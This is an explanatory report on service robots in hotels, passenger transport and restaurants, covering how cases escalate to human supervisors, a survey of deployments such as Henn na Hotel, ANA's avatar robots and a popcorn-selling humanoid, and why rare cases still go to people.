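# Service robots with human supervisors in hotels, passenger transport and restaurants

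## What supervised service robots are and how a case reaches a person

A service robot is a machine that does useful work for people outside factory production. In hotels, railway stations, airports and restaurants, service robots greet guests, answer questions, carry luggage and bring food to tables. A human supervisor, either in the building or in an office hundreds of kilometres away, handles the cases that a robot cannot finish or is not allowed to settle. Handing a case from the robot to the supervisor is called an escalation.

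The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, reported sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24% on the year, in a press release printed as LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figure covers 238 suppliers who answered a survey, and the IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of the total, and hospitality robots came second. These figures do not show how many robots face customers, because IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* classes a robot that carries plates through a restaurant as transport, alongside warehouse carriers. The hospitality class includes both machines that prepare food and drink and machines that guide, inform or connect visitors, such as a robot at a hotel reception.

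Some of these machines are also less independent than the word "robot" suggests. The draft robotics vocabulary from the international standards body ISO (2025) reserves the word for a programmed mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and defines autonomy as the ability to do a task based on the machine's own state and sensing, without human intervention. The draft therefore classes a remote-controlled arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, but hotels and airlines use the word "robot" more loosely.

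### The machines

A humanoid has a head, a torso and arms. Under the ISO draft, it should also look and move like a human, legs included, but in everyday usage the word also covers machines whose upper body sits on a wheeled base. The arms matter most because a machine with working hands could lift a suitcase, press a lift button or pass a key card across a desk. Hotels have begun to test humanoids, including a hotel in Bratislava in July 2026, according to Noviny.sk's *Robot, ktorý vás privíta* (2026). Humanoids are still rare. The IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were sold worldwide in 2025. It describes most current uses as specialized and often dependent on a remote human operator, and lists reliable handling of objects among the capabilities still missing.

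Many robots with faces only talk to people and never handle objects. In late summer 2026, Osaka Metro tested a robot attendant that stood in front of a station's ticket gates and used Google's Gemini model to answer passengers' questions in about 60 languages, according to News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot*. Mark (2026), in *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills*, describes reception robots at the Henn na Hotel in Tokyo that greet guests, check them in and give tourist information. Some resemble Japanese women, and others are talking velociraptors. These robots' bodies are mostly for presentation, and much of their work could run on a tablet. Zahir (2026), in *The Coldest Check-In*, complains that some American hotels have replaced their desk staff with tablets and virtual agents.

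A tray robot, by contrast, is a wheeled cabinet with shelves, no arms and often little ability to converse. It can find its way across a mapped floor, stop for a child and wait beside a table. It cannot load itself in the kitchen or set down a bowl of soup, so a cook or waiter fills the shelves and the guest usually empties them. The IFR scheme separates indoor carriers that meet only trained workers from those that meet the public, because a robot in a dining room has to anticipate unsafe behaviour by people with no instruction about it, and slow down or stop. Bigger carriers work on the same principle. Toohey (2026) reports in *A Shenzhen hotel plans to use a fully robotic staff* that a wheeled model from the Chinese maker Pudu Robotics, with a payload of 300 kg, hauled luggage and rode the lift by itself in a demonstration. This shows that the machine can do so at least once, under conditions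 the maker chose.

An avatar robot lets a distant person see, speak and sometimes move about through it. It is usually a screen, a camera and a microphone on a movable stand. All Nippon Airways (ANA) has begun placing such robots at regional Japanese airports. Japan Today's *ANA launches inter-airport remote passenger support via telepresence robots* describes a press demonstration in Hiroshima in which someone playing a passenger pressed a button. An employee at Kansai International Airport, near Osaka, then appeared on the screen and explained where to find the check-in kiosks, with the robot only relaying the conversation.

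### The people behind the machines

The simplest backup is a colleague in the same room. A person on site can do things the robot cannot, such as pick up a dropped plate, drag a stalled machine out of a doorway or sit down with an upset guest. The Henn na Hotel keeps what Mark calls a small army of human "stagehands", who deal with mishaps, tidy the bedrooms, water the plants and clear the cobwebs. The drawback is that somebody has to be there, which many employers hoped to avoid.

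With remote assistance, a distant person advises or approves and the robot carries out the action itself. For example, a supervisor picks the right one of two similar bookings on a screen, and the robot goes on with the check-in. With teleoperation, the distant person moves the robot directly, in real time, through a joystick or a headset. *MoRoCo* (2025), a scheme for coordinating several operators and many robots over patchy radio links, handles the two differently. A robot can send data to any operator for confirmation, and the request is complete when the corrected data comes back. It can also request direct assistance at its own position for a stated length of time. An operator can demand remote access to a particular robot, but that demand counts as met only if a chain of communication reaches the robot for the whole period. A confirmation may take the supervisor a few seconds, while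 teleoperation takes as long as the job does and needs a live connection throughout.

In an intermediate mode, which the ISO draft calls semi-autonomous, the program and a person control the robot's motion at the same time, and either can override the other. For example, the person may steer around a trolley while the program still brakes for a pedestrian. A robot can switch between several of these modes during a single errand.

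A more important distinction is between a robot that works alone and calls for help and a robot that a person operates throughout. When a tray robot gets stuck behind a pushchair and a waiter frees it, human labour is needed only for the exception, and one can ask how often exceptions occur. When an airline employee speaks through an avatar robot, the employee handles the case from the start, so nothing escalates from machine to person, though the employee may refer the case to a manager. The two kinds of robot can look identical on video, and a guest in the lobby may be unable to tell them apart. If an employee soothes a furious passenger through an avatar robot, that is evidence about the employee and the video link, not about what software could do in the same situation. Sales statistics do not separate the two kinds either, because the IFR puts robotic information desks and telepresence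 robots into one class. Because so many humanoids still depend on teleoperation, a humanoid behind a hotel desk could be either kind until its owner discloses which.

### How an escalation starts

There are four ways for a case to leave the robot's hands.

A robot's software can send an alert to a person, usually because a corridor is blocked, the speech recognizer cannot match a sentence to anything, or a timer has run out. A fixed timer is crude because it treats a robot that is slowly succeeding like one that is making no progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) presents an alternative for robots that explore an area, an alert policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The policy adapts its requests to how much progress the robot is making alone and how earlier interventions turned out. The paper leaves to future work the case where several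 robots need the same operator at once, which a support desk shared between hotels would face every busy evening.

A guest can ask for a person by pressing a help button, telling the robot, or giving up on it and walking over to a staff member. The robot does not have to detect its own failure, but there must be a help button that the guest can find. A spoken request is of little use if the speech recognition has failed.

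*The supervisor notices a problem.* A robot that sends a traveller to the wrong platform in fluent Korean raises no alarm, and the traveller may not notice the mistake until the train fails to come. Only somebody who is watching, or who reads the transcript later, will catch it. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots after their initial programming, a floor operator walks among the robots with a small wireless keyboard and can immediately force any of them into a takeover state. A predictive model can also flag a robot. In both cases, the system notifies a teleoperator and sends the robot's camera feed to that person's virtual-reality display. These robots were in training and not serving customers, but the division of labour would carry over. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people with different levels of experience who supervised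 remote robots, concludes that such systems need to let humans intervene on their own initiative and let robots request help.

*A fixed rule requires a person.* A hotel may require staff to approve every refund, or forbid robots to hand over alcohol. These cases go to a human even when the robot is working perfectly. Nobody has to detect a problem, so this is the most predictable of the four routes and the one that does not become rarer as the software improves.

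Every escalation leads to a handover, in which the supervisor has to understand the situation and take control. A remote supervisor who was helping someone else ten seconds earlier needs a briefing first, unlike a waiter who has watched the whole scene.

### One check-in, step by step

In an invented example, a guest arrives at a city hotel at eleven at night. The reception robot can talk, scan documents, take card payments and dispense key cards. One night employee is elsewhere in the building, and a remote supervisor covers this hotel and several others.

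The robot greets the guest and settles on a language, which normally takes seconds. Suppose the guest is crying because a bag with medicine in it was left on the train. The speech recognizer may still process the words correctly, and the guest may even answer the scripted questions, so nothing obvious triggers an alert. The case reaches a person if the guest asks for one or if somebody sees the camera picture. A better system might also send an alert at signs of distress, though this would cause some false alarms, for example when a guest has a cold.

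The robot then scans the guest's identity document. Suppose the passport says "Johansson" but the booking is under "Johanson", so an exact search finds nothing. A cautious design accepts only exact matches, because accepting near ones would give one guest the other's room on a night when a Johanson and a Johansson are both due. It sends near matches to the remote supervisor, who compares the telephone number or the arrival date and confirms the booking. This is purely remote assistance, since the robot then carries on with the check-in. If the scanner cannot read the passport, or a rule requires a person to look at it, the employee has to come to the desk or inspect the document by camera.

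The robot then opens the booking. The hotel has sold more rooms than it has, and none is left for this guest. The robot has understood everything correctly, but it does not have the authority to decide whether to move a later arrival, pay for a taxi and a bed elsewhere, or offer an upgrade that is being held for someone else. Most managers would want a fixed rule that sends the case to a person before the robot tells the guest anything.

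Payment comes next. If the terminal declines the card, the robot can ask the guest to try again or use another. After a second refusal, someone must decide whether to take cash, accept payment in the morning or turn the guest away. An employer will probably not leave these decisions about trust and money to a machine. Tact also matters, because announcing a declined card at normal speaking volume in a full lobby embarrasses the guest before anyone can help.

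The robot's last step is to encode a key card for the room and push it out of a slot. Problems at this stage tend to be mechanical, such as a jammed slot or a card that does not open the door. A remote supervisor can cancel the old code and issue a new one, but can remove a bent card from the dispenser only if the robot has an arm to teleoperate. If it has no arm and the night employee is away, the guest cannot get into a room they have already paid for.

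### Two measures, and why employers want the robots

The intervention rate is how often a person steps in, measured per task, per hour or per kilometre. The unit affects how high the rate seems. A tray robot that makes 200 deliveries in a ten-hour day and needs help four times has a rate of two interventions per hundred deliveries, or one every two and a half hours. The rate also depends on what staff count, since a waiter who nudges a chair out of the robot's path may not think of that as an intervention and is unlikely to record it.

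The supervision ratio is the number of robots that one supervisor looks after at the same time. In the typical set-up of *HELP*, two people supervise twelve robots, an average of six each. But all twelve robots depend on a single teleoperator, because one person only takes over remotely while the other resets machines and watches the floor.

The more often robots need help, the shorter each case must be for one supervisor to keep up. If each of twelve robots needs help once an hour and each case takes three minutes, the cases fill 36 minutes of the supervisor's hour. At five minutes each, they fill the whole hour, and a guest has to wait whenever two calls coincide. An employer who wants to save on wages therefore needs few cases, short ones, or both.

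Saving on wages is one of several reasons to use these robots. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom*, published in October 2025, names staff shortages as a key driver of purchases and notes that more and more companies subscribe to or rent their robots, which avoids the upfront cost. A hotel executive quoted by Mark attributes the renewed interest mainly to labour costs, which have surged in Europe and the United States. Managers at the Henn na Hotel have claimed that robots could eventually save 75% of labour costs, a forecast that is hard to reconcile with the need for people behind the scenes. Osaka Metro hopes that a talking robot will free station staff to watch over passengers' safety, and News On Japan mentions the growing number of foreign visitors as a further reason. Quiet hours are also a reason, because a night desk or a small airport between flights needs somebody present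 for only a handful of questions.

An avatar robot can meet several of these needs without automating anything. ANA still pays a person for every conversation, but according to Japan Today, one team in Kansai with experience helping international travellers can serve several airports that have few staff. The airline is also considering letting employees do the work from home.

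## Deployment reports: which jobs the robots hold

A report that a hotel or an airport "has" a robot may mean that the robot is in service, on trial or only announced. A robot in service works on ordinary days with no planned end date. A robot is on trial if its operator calls the work a test or has set an end date. A robot is only announced if it has been publicized but has not served customers.

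### Hotels

Japan's Henn na Hotel, whose name means "weird hotel", has used robots for nearly every hotel job. The first one opened in July 2015 beside a theme park in Nagasaki prefecture, and branches in Tokyo and other cities followed. In the original scheme, as the law firm Reed Smith describes it, one robot might check a guest in, another might carry the suitcases and lead the way to the room, and a robot might have cleaned the room. Face recognition could open the door and switch on the air conditioning, and the wardrobe steamed and pressed clothes hung in it. The robot dinosaurs at the front desk spoke Japanese, English, Chinese or Korean. Reed Smith recalls that many pundits saw this as the future of hospitality because robots cost so much less than hiring and training people.

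In January 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Nagasaki hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots because of everyday problems. Two luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms, and rain or snow could stop them on the way. A doll-shaped assistant in the bedrooms mistook one guest's snoring for a request and kept waking the guest to ask for it again. The dinosaur robots could not copy passports, so employees did it for them. Guests called the staff for help with the robots so often that the robots added to the staff's work.

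In September 2026 the Tokyo hotel still had its robot receptionists, with human "stagehands" behind the scenes, according to Mark. The most labour-intensive jobs have therefore gone back to people, and the robots have kept the work that guests come to see. Because this is regular service eleven years after the opening, it is stronger evidence than any pilot. It is a poor guide to an ordinary business hotel, though, where few guests book a room to see robots.

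Humanoids at other hotels have much narrower jobs. In July 2026 a hotel in Bratislava put a humanoid called Robi at its reception. *Kam do mesta?* (2026), from the Slovak news channel ta3, lists its duties as giving information about the hotel and tips on what to do in the city. Noviny.sk describes the hotel as testing the robot. Neither duty requires access to bookings or payments. Recommending a closed museum might waste an hour of a guest's time, which is less serious than a check-in mistake that puts a stranger in the guest's room. Reception staff are presumably nearby to handle everything else.

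The humanoid concierge planned for the Novotel Singapore on Stevens would have a similar job but cover more topics. The workforce company YYForce announced the robot, called Six Seven, on 24 November 2026. According to AiSeek's *YYForce announces Six Seven, a humanoid concierge planned for a Singapore hotel* (2026), YYForce has trained it to answer questions about the hotel's restaurants, menus, opening hours and daily events, and about routes, transport and sights nearby. It is also meant to tell interactive stories to families. The body is reportedly a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, and a computer inside the robot handles the conversation. YYForce developed and checked the system in simulation, so it has no results from a real lobby yet.

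YYForce has not given a starting date or the number of robots. AiSeek notes that the company also has not disclosed how fast Six Seven answers, how long it can work alone or how much human supervision it will need. The job amounts to an experiment. Mike Fu, the company's chief executive, presented it as a way to find out whether the robot can be warm and accurate with guests and useful to the hotel. The release lists the accuracy of answers and the timing of the deployment among the risks.

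Hotels in Singapore have used robots for almost a decade, mostly for simpler work. Pereira and Cayla, two Singapore academics, write that Hotel Jen introduced the robots Jeno and Jena at its two properties there in 2017 to handle room-service orders. The robots could ride the lifts and greet guests. Pereira and Cayla link such purchases to hotels' trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and warn that relying too much on technology would be short-sighted.

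Room delivery is probably the clearest case of a hotel robot doing useful work. An American hotel operator writing for 4Hoteliers says the night shift likes it because front-desk agents no longer have to lock the door at two in the morning to take toothpaste upstairs. The operator's other robots vacuum long corridors, which reduces the strain on housekeepers' backs. Both jobs are repetitive, need no judgement about the guest and take place on floors that the hotel can map in advance. The desk agent presumably still loads the toothpaste and is alerted if the robot gets stuck. The operator says no robot has made an employee obsolete, but this is an employer's claim, and employees may or may not agree. The operator also acknowledges the financial motive, citing minimum wages of $30 an hour in Los Angeles and $25 in San Diego.

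A Travel Weekly writer who stayed at a hotel in Beijing praises both the hotel's robot and a "very human plumber", who did different jobs. The writer suggests that travellers will judge hotels by whether somebody is ready to step in when something goes wrong.

The hotel planned with Pudu Robotics in Shenzhen would return to the 2015 ambition of a hotel run by robots. Its machines are to handle check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security by 2027, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027*. Wheeled robots already take small orders to rooms, and a hotel built around them could avoid the steps and outdoor paths that the luggage carriers in Nagasaki could not manage. Cleaning is more doubtful, because vacuuming a corridor is much easier than stripping a bed, finding an earring in the sheets or deciding whether a stained towel can go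 back on the rail. Henn na once left its rooms to robots but now has people tidy them. The Shenzhen hotel has not opened yet, so "robot-run" describes what a manufacturer hopes to sell.

### Airports and stations

ANA's avatar robots, called newme, are in service but do nothing on their own, since an employee conducts every conversation. Japan Today reports two at Hiroshima and plans for up to two each at Komatsu, Nagasaki, Tottori and Tsushima by the end of October 2026. The team at Kansai would then cover at most ten robots at five airports. Each conversation occupies one employee for as long as it lasts, so the saving in staff time comes from the quiet hours between flights.

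Before the rollout, ANA tested newme at Tokyo's Haneda airport and analysed more than 25,000 interactions with customers, according to Falconer (2026), in *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using 'newme' robots*. The airline now wants to count what passengers ask at regional airports, which it has never been able to do. It plans to decide on further locations after measuring the effect on satisfaction and daily operations. The number of interactions at Haneda is good evidence that passengers will talk to an employee on a screen. The test also gave ANA a large sample of real questions with a trained person's answers, which most owners of talking robots lack. If most of the questions are about the way to the check-in kiosks, software could take over much of the work, although ANA's stated purpose is to improve the service its staff provide.

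China Eastern has gone further by letting a robot handle transactions. Its wheeled robot Xiaodong can check passengers in, upgrade their cabin and issue flight delay certificates. It also tells jokes and talks about the weather. The Beijing News (新京报) describes the robot in *做航食、跑运输、办业务 航空大会机器人挺忙* (2026), a report from an aviation convention in September, and says it is on trial at Beijing Daxing airport. An upgrade changes a booking and usually costs money, so a misunderstanding matters more than it would in a chat about restaurants. It is unclear how a dispute over the price would reach an employee.

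The newspaper described two more robots from the Daxing trial that were on show at the convention. One carries paperwork to flight crews in a box with a combination lock, and the other hauls up to 150 kg of oversized luggage. A staff member at the stand said the paperwork robot travels at about 6 metres a second. The newspaper printed this figure without questioning it, though a speed of more than 21 km/h is hard to imagine in a crowded terminal. The staff member may have misspoken or meant the top speed on an empty floor.

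The most convincing figure from the same convention is for a machine that passengers never meet. A row of arms with suction cups packs bread, milk, juice and napkins into meal boxes. 新京报 reports that the arms had packed about 640,000 boxes since June, or roughly 6,000 a day. Staff had counted another 3,100 by ten o'clock that morning. The arms do a single task, with packages of known shape in a known place. The newspaper gives no counts for Xiaodong, which has to deal with whatever a passenger says.

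Falconer (2026), in *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility*, reports a trial of four self-driving wheelchairs at Zurich Airport in November 2026. These robots clearly need backup. A stalled tray robot delays a meal, but a passenger who has trouble walking cannot easily get out of a stalled wheelchair to look for help, and may miss a flight.

Shenzhen Metro introduced Xiaosuan, a wheeled "guide dog", for a comparable group of passengers, people with impaired sight. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Metro to expand AI robotic guide dog service* (2026) reports that the robot assisted 87 passengers at Huangmugang station and that the operator moved it into regular service after a six-month pilot, with more stations to follow in 2026. If all 87 came during the pilot, that is about one passenger every two days at one of the city's busiest interchanges.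 An employee could have walked with each of them. Saved wages cannot justify the robot at this volume, but the independence it gives passengers may well do so, since some would rather not ask for help.

Osaka Metro's talking humanoid had the shortest deployment of these robots, at Umeda Station from 31 August to 6 September 2026. News On Japan says it was developed by the telecoms company KDDI and AVITA, a firm headed by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. When one passenger asked for a good takoyaki restaurant, the robot recommended Hanadako, in a nearby food arcade, and said it appeared to be open. The passenger was pleased that it named a well-known place. Recommending a famous restaurant is an easy test, and the passenger could check the answer, whereas a lost tourist asking about transfers could not.

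Another user in Osaka remarked that station staff often look busy, so a robot is easier to approach with a casual question. The operator hoped to free its employees for safety work, but passengers may have asked the robot some questions that they would not have asked a person. Answering those questions helps passengers but saves staff no time, so the robot's tally may overstate the time saved. The partners planned to examine the obstacles to regular service once the week was over.

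Humanoids also gave directions in the metro of Hefei, in eastern China, during the busy travel season of February 2026. Farrant (2026), in *Is this the future of train travel?*, describes them as part of a "robot cluster" that also includes four-legged inspection robots and drones and is meant to support the staff. The inspection machines can work in tunnels away from passengers, so the cluster would be useful to the metro even if no one asked the humanoids for directions.

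Japan Airlines' humanoid robot trial at Haneda covers airfield work, not passenger service. It began in May 2026 with two Chinese-made robots, whose tasks include moving containers and working the levers that hold them in place, according to Jiji Press' *JAL to Test Humanoid Robots for Airport Ground Handling Work* (2026). The article mentions autonomous operation only as a future plan, so people evidently still control the robots to some degree. STAT Times' *Japan trials humanoid robots to transform airport ground handling* adds baggage loading and cabin cleaning to the tasks and gives 2028 as the project's end date.

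The airline chose a human shape because ground crews work with many kinds of equipment in tight spaces around the aircraft, and earlier single-purpose machines could not adapt, according to Future Travel Experience's *Japan Airlines and GMO AI & Robotics launch humanoid robot experiment* (2026). A robot with arms and legs could in principle use the existing equipment without changes. The partners are starting cautiously by mapping the work to find where a humanoid could operate safely, then repeating the movements in simulated airport conditions. There are only two robots and roughly 4,000 ground workers, so the experiment will not ease a labour shortage soon.

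### Inside trains, aircraft and a cruise ship

A robot has served passengers inside a train, in a modest way. On aircraft there has been a demonstration but no service.

A humanoid attendant worked on China's G41 train, known as the "Xizi", in February 2026. It greeted passengers at the carriage doors and patrolled the compartments beside the crew, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Robot attendant makes debut on Xizi train* (2026). Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Meet 'Fuxing', the Robot Train Attendant*, report that the robot, named Fuxing, also answered questions and made small talk during the Spring Festival rush. One passenger asked about the wifi and got a reply in seconds. The crew adjusted the robot one last time before departure and were on hand throughout, so they were both its technicians and its backup. The two accounts come from a city government and a state newspaper,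 which are unlikely to be very critical, and neither shows whether Fuxing remained in service after the holiday.

Another robot on a Chinese train that month was there only to entertain. CGTN's *Bionic robot wows passengers aboard Spring Festival train* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 danced in the aisles of the T48 from Qiqihar to Beijing.

On 12 November 2025, the Russian low-cost airline Pobeda took a G1 named Volodya on a domestic passenger flight. The robot greeted passengers at the gate and on board, mimicked the safety demonstration and interacted with people during the flight, according to One Mile at a Time's *Russian Airline Operates Flight With Humanoid Robot Flight Attendant Helper*. View from the Wing's *Aeroflot Tests Humanoid Robot as a Flight Attendant* adds that it sat down for take-off and landing, and that some footage shows it checking boarding passes. It served no food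 or drinks (Thu Thao, 2025, *Russia's airline debuts world's first humanoid robot flight attendant*), and the human crew kept full responsibility for service and safety (van der Hoeven, *Pobeda Tests Unitree Humanoid Robot as Cabin Crew*).

Two accounts describe this flight as going from Moscow to Ulyanovsk and two give the opposite direction, perhaps because the robot flew both legs. One Mile at a Time reports that Volodya uses reinforcement learning to copy real flight attendants, while van der Hoeven and View from the Wing call its gestures pre-programmed. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a robot may learn to balance by trial and error and still move its arms to a fixed script, but the first implies a more capable robot.

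One Mile at a Time calls the flight a one-time publicity stunt and notes that a video screen can also give a safety demonstration. According to View from the Wing, the G1 cannot reliably stay upright in turbulence. It could fall on passengers in aisle seats. The law on cabin crew is a separate obstacle.

A humanoid robot can also board an aircraft as a customer. In the spring of 2026, a Dallas company that rents out robots for events bought a full-price Southwest seat from Oakland to San Diego for Bebop, a machine about 120 cm tall. Bebop posed for selfies in the terminal, and its presence on the flight raised safety concerns (eWeek, *Robot Passenger 'Bebop' Triggers Airline Safety Concerns*, 2026).

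There is less evidence from ships. The Chinese line Adora Cruises and the Malaysian agency Hwajing Travel, working with two Malaysian tourism bodies, unveiled a "Robot Cultural Ambassador" for the ship Adora Mediterranea (Cruise Industry News, *Adora and Hwajing Travel Unveil Robot Ambassador on Mediterranea*, 2026). Visitors to a Malaysian travel fair saw it first (TTR Weekly, *Robot joins Adora Mediterranea crew*, 2026). The partners intended it for the ship's season from Port Klang, near Kuala Lumpur. *Adora Cruises selects Port Klang for first overseas homeport deployment* (Puvaneswary, 2026) gives the season's dates as 24 November to 14 December and the ship's capacity as 2,680 passengers.

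*Port Klang Welcomes Adora Mediterranea for Malaysia Homeport Season* (Cruise Industry News, 2026) confirms that the ship arrived and the season began, but the robot's work on board has only been announced. The robot's title suggests that it is a host or entertainer. Three weeks is a short engagement, and if the robot breaks down at sea without the supplier's technician on board, the repair has to wait until the next port.

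### Restaurants, cafés and shops

In restaurants, humanoid waiters compete with tray robots, which are cheaper, simpler and almost certainly more common. The IFR's figures for 2025 do not list tray robots separately but include them among 117,500 transport and logistics robots. If only one in ten of those carried food in a dining room or a hotel, there would be 11,750 of them, more than the roughly 7,000 full-size humanoids sold that year for all purposes, including research and factory work. The real share is unknown, and the humanoid figure excludes small models such as the G1.

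Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) includes a photograph of a humanoid delivering food to diners in a Shenzhen restaurant on 4 August 2026. The photograph cannot show whether someone off camera was controlling the robot, or whether it was still there the following week. A humanoid could use its hands to put a bowl on the table and clear it away afterwards, but a cabinet on wheels carries several orders at once and does not fall over. To pay for a humanoid, a restaurant would have to place a very high value on having the robot itself move dishes between shelf and table.

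*My robot concierge* (Gross, 2026) describes Mika, one of two "tele-barista pilots" at Tokyo's Avatar Robot Café DAWN. Mika is a former competitive barista who now has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. Mika brews coffee through a robot, leads daily demonstrations and chats with travellers from behind the bar. The robot lets Mika keep working as a barista; the café saves no wages by using it and does not try to. The café is also the clearest example of a business that makes the person behind an avatar robot the main attraction.

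At the K11 cinema in Shenzhen, a humanoid robot made by the local company Dobot sells popcorn. It takes a paper cup, holds it under the dispenser, seals it and hands it over. 程 reports in *Hello,机器人员工* that it can work 14 hours without a break and makes and sells more than 1,000 cups a day, with no errors. Making 1,000 cups in 14 hours means one about every 50 seconds, so those two figures are at least consistent.

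At first, the robot crushed cups by gripping too hard and scattered popcorn while filling them. If a customer moved a cup or something spilled, it stopped working. Dobot's founder, Liu Peichao, told 程 that precise movements from the laboratory failed in an open setting because too many things could vary. This is one of the few deployment reports in which a manufacturer describes what went wrong, although it presents the problems as already overcome. Any other shop that wanted to buy the robot would need to know whether the developers taught it to cope with a moved cup or the cinema arranged the counter so that customers could no longer reach one.

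In June 2026, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described a 24-hour pop-up shop in a portable capsule on Hong Kong's Hung Hom waterfront. Its only attendant was to be Xiao Gai, a humanoid robot about 168 cm tall made by the Beijing company Galbot. Xiao Gai was to stock the shelves, pick out what customers ordered and take them through the checkout. The products range from snacks to over-the-counter medicines. Galbot says the robot can converse in several languages.

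The claim of "no human employees" applies only to the inside of the capsule. People still have to deliver the goods and respond if the robot drops a bottle at four in the morning or a customer asks whether two medicines can be taken together. Whoever responds may be far away, like the workers in Manila who take over shelf-stocking robots in Japanese shops when the robots get stuck. Galbot projects that the novelty will raise the number of people in the area by up to 40%, but Landymore reports plans for another 100 such shops in ten cities. Later shops would be less novel, so they would have to depend on sales.

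### The deployments side by side

| Robot and place | What it does alone | Who backs it up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception robots, Henn na Hotel, Tokyo | Greet guests, check them in, give tourist information | "Stagehands" in the building | In service |
| Delivery and vacuum robots, American hotels | Take small items to rooms, vacuum corridors | Desk and housekeeping staff | In service |
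| Robi, Bratislava hotel | Answers questions about the hotel and the city | Presumably reception staff | On trial in July 2026 |
| Six Seven, Novotel Singapore on Stevens | Planned: answers to guests' questions, storytelling | Undisclosed | Announced, no starting date |
| Pudu hotel, Shenzhen | Planned: check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service, security | Unclear | Announced for 2027 |
| newme, Hiroshima and four more regional airports | Nothing; it relays an employee | Team at Kansai, for every conversation | In service at Hiroshima; the others due by end of October 2026 |
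| Xiaodong, Beijing Daxing airport | Check-in, upgrades, delay certificates | Unclear | On trial |
| Self-driving wheelchairs, Zurich Airport | Carry passengers with reduced mobility | Unclear | On trial |
| Xiaosuan, Shenzhen Metro | Guides passengers with impaired sight | Unclear | In service after a pilot |
| Talking humanoid, Osaka Metro | Gives directions and local tips | Presumably station staff | One-week trial, over |
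| Ground-handling humanoids, Haneda | Little as yet; autonomy is a later aim | Project and ground staff | On trial until 2028, no contact with passengers |
| Fuxing, G41 train | Greets, patrols, answers questions | Train crew | Worked in February 2026; later status unclear |
| Volodya, Pobeda flight | Greetings and scripted gestures | Flight attendants | Demonstration in November 2025 |
| Cultural ambassador, Adora Mediterranea | Planned: interaction with passengers | Unclear | Announced for November and December 2026 |
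| Humanoid waiter, Shenzhen restaurant | Appears to carry food to diners | Unclear | Seen at work in August 2026 |
| Barista robot, Café DAWN, Tokyo | Nothing; a distant pilot runs it | The pilot, throughout | In service |
| Popcorn seller, K11 cinema, Shenzhen | Fills, seals and hands over cups | Unclear | At work in early 2026 |
| Xiao Gai, Hong Kong capsule shop | Planned: stocking, picking, checkout | Undisclosed | Announced in June 2026 |

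Robots already in use tend to have narrow jobs, a person close by, or a person who does the talking. The more a robot is meant to decide with nobody nearby, the more likely it is to be still in testing or not yet in use. Henn na's check-in desk is the main exception, and it relies on a large support staff.

### What such reports can show

A deployment report is decent evidence that a robot exists and has been used around customers. It is weaker evidence of how well the robot works, because the people who know usually have a stake in the answer. Manufacturers want orders, and operators don't want to look foolish for putting a humanoid in the lobby. Newspapers often get their figures from staff on site.

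Production figures do not show how many robots work in hotels, passenger transport or restaurants, because a finished robot may go to a laboratory, a warehouse or a trade-fair stand. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company Agibot's output reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, and that its executives regard 2026 as the year such robots enter large-scale commercial use. They also say the industry is moving on from customer pilots, which implies that many of its customers have been running pilots until now.

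The counts from working robots have a different weakness, which is that they include completed tasks but not how often employees helped. The popcorn seller's thousand cups and the guide robot's 87 passengers would be counted the same way whether an employee stepped in once a month or every ten minutes. A report of "zero errors" does not rule out frequent help either. If an attendant wipes up a spill and puts the cup back where the robot expects it, the sale goes through and no error is recorded.

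News coverage also clusters around a robot's first day. Reporters seldom return when a hotel puts its robot in storage, so failures are under-represented. The Nagasaki hotel's robot cuts made headlines because the hotel was already famous. A small hotel that gave up on one humanoid would probably get no coverage.

AiSeek lists the gaps in the information about Six Seven: how quickly the robot answers, how long it runs alone and how much supervision it needs. It would be sensible to ask the same questions about every other deployment, and the answers are not hard to collect. The cinema in Shenzhen, for example, could use a notepad to tally the cups sold and the times an employee had to reach over the counter.

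## Why hard cases go to people: the reasoning

A case may go to a person for any of four reasons. The robot may have seen too few similar cases, or small errors may have built up over a long job. The harm from a mistake may far outweigh the few minutes a person would spend on the case. Or the decision, such as waiving a fee or refusing a guest, may need somebody with the authority to make it and answer for it. These reasons differ in strength, and better software would remove only some of them.

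### Unusual cases

Most check-ins are alike, and a robot can learn them from thousands of examples. Unusual check-ins are harder to learn because there are so many kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand different problems can occur at a hotel desk, such as a guest with two passports in different names or a booking by a company that has since gone bankrupt. If each occurs once in 20,000 check-ins, together they affect 5% of guests. But at a desk with 50 check-ins a day, any particular problem occurs only about once every 400 days, so the desk's records contain almost no examples of it for a robot to learn from.

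Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty in driving. A neural network learns by averaging the adjustments computed from its training examples. If one example in a million bears on safety, the rest add noise to that average and no information. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the irrelevant examples contributed exactly zero. Training only on the rare cases would help, but somebody has to identify them first, including near misses as well as crashes.

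Hotels can learn from rare events more easily than carmakers can. Liu and Feng estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles before a fatal crash. Most oddities at a front desk are harmless enough that a hotel can let them happen and record them. A chain of 100 hotels like the one above could pool its records and see each oddity every four days. Driverless taxis have also entered regular service since 2022, so learning from rare events is evidently possible, though slow and expensive.

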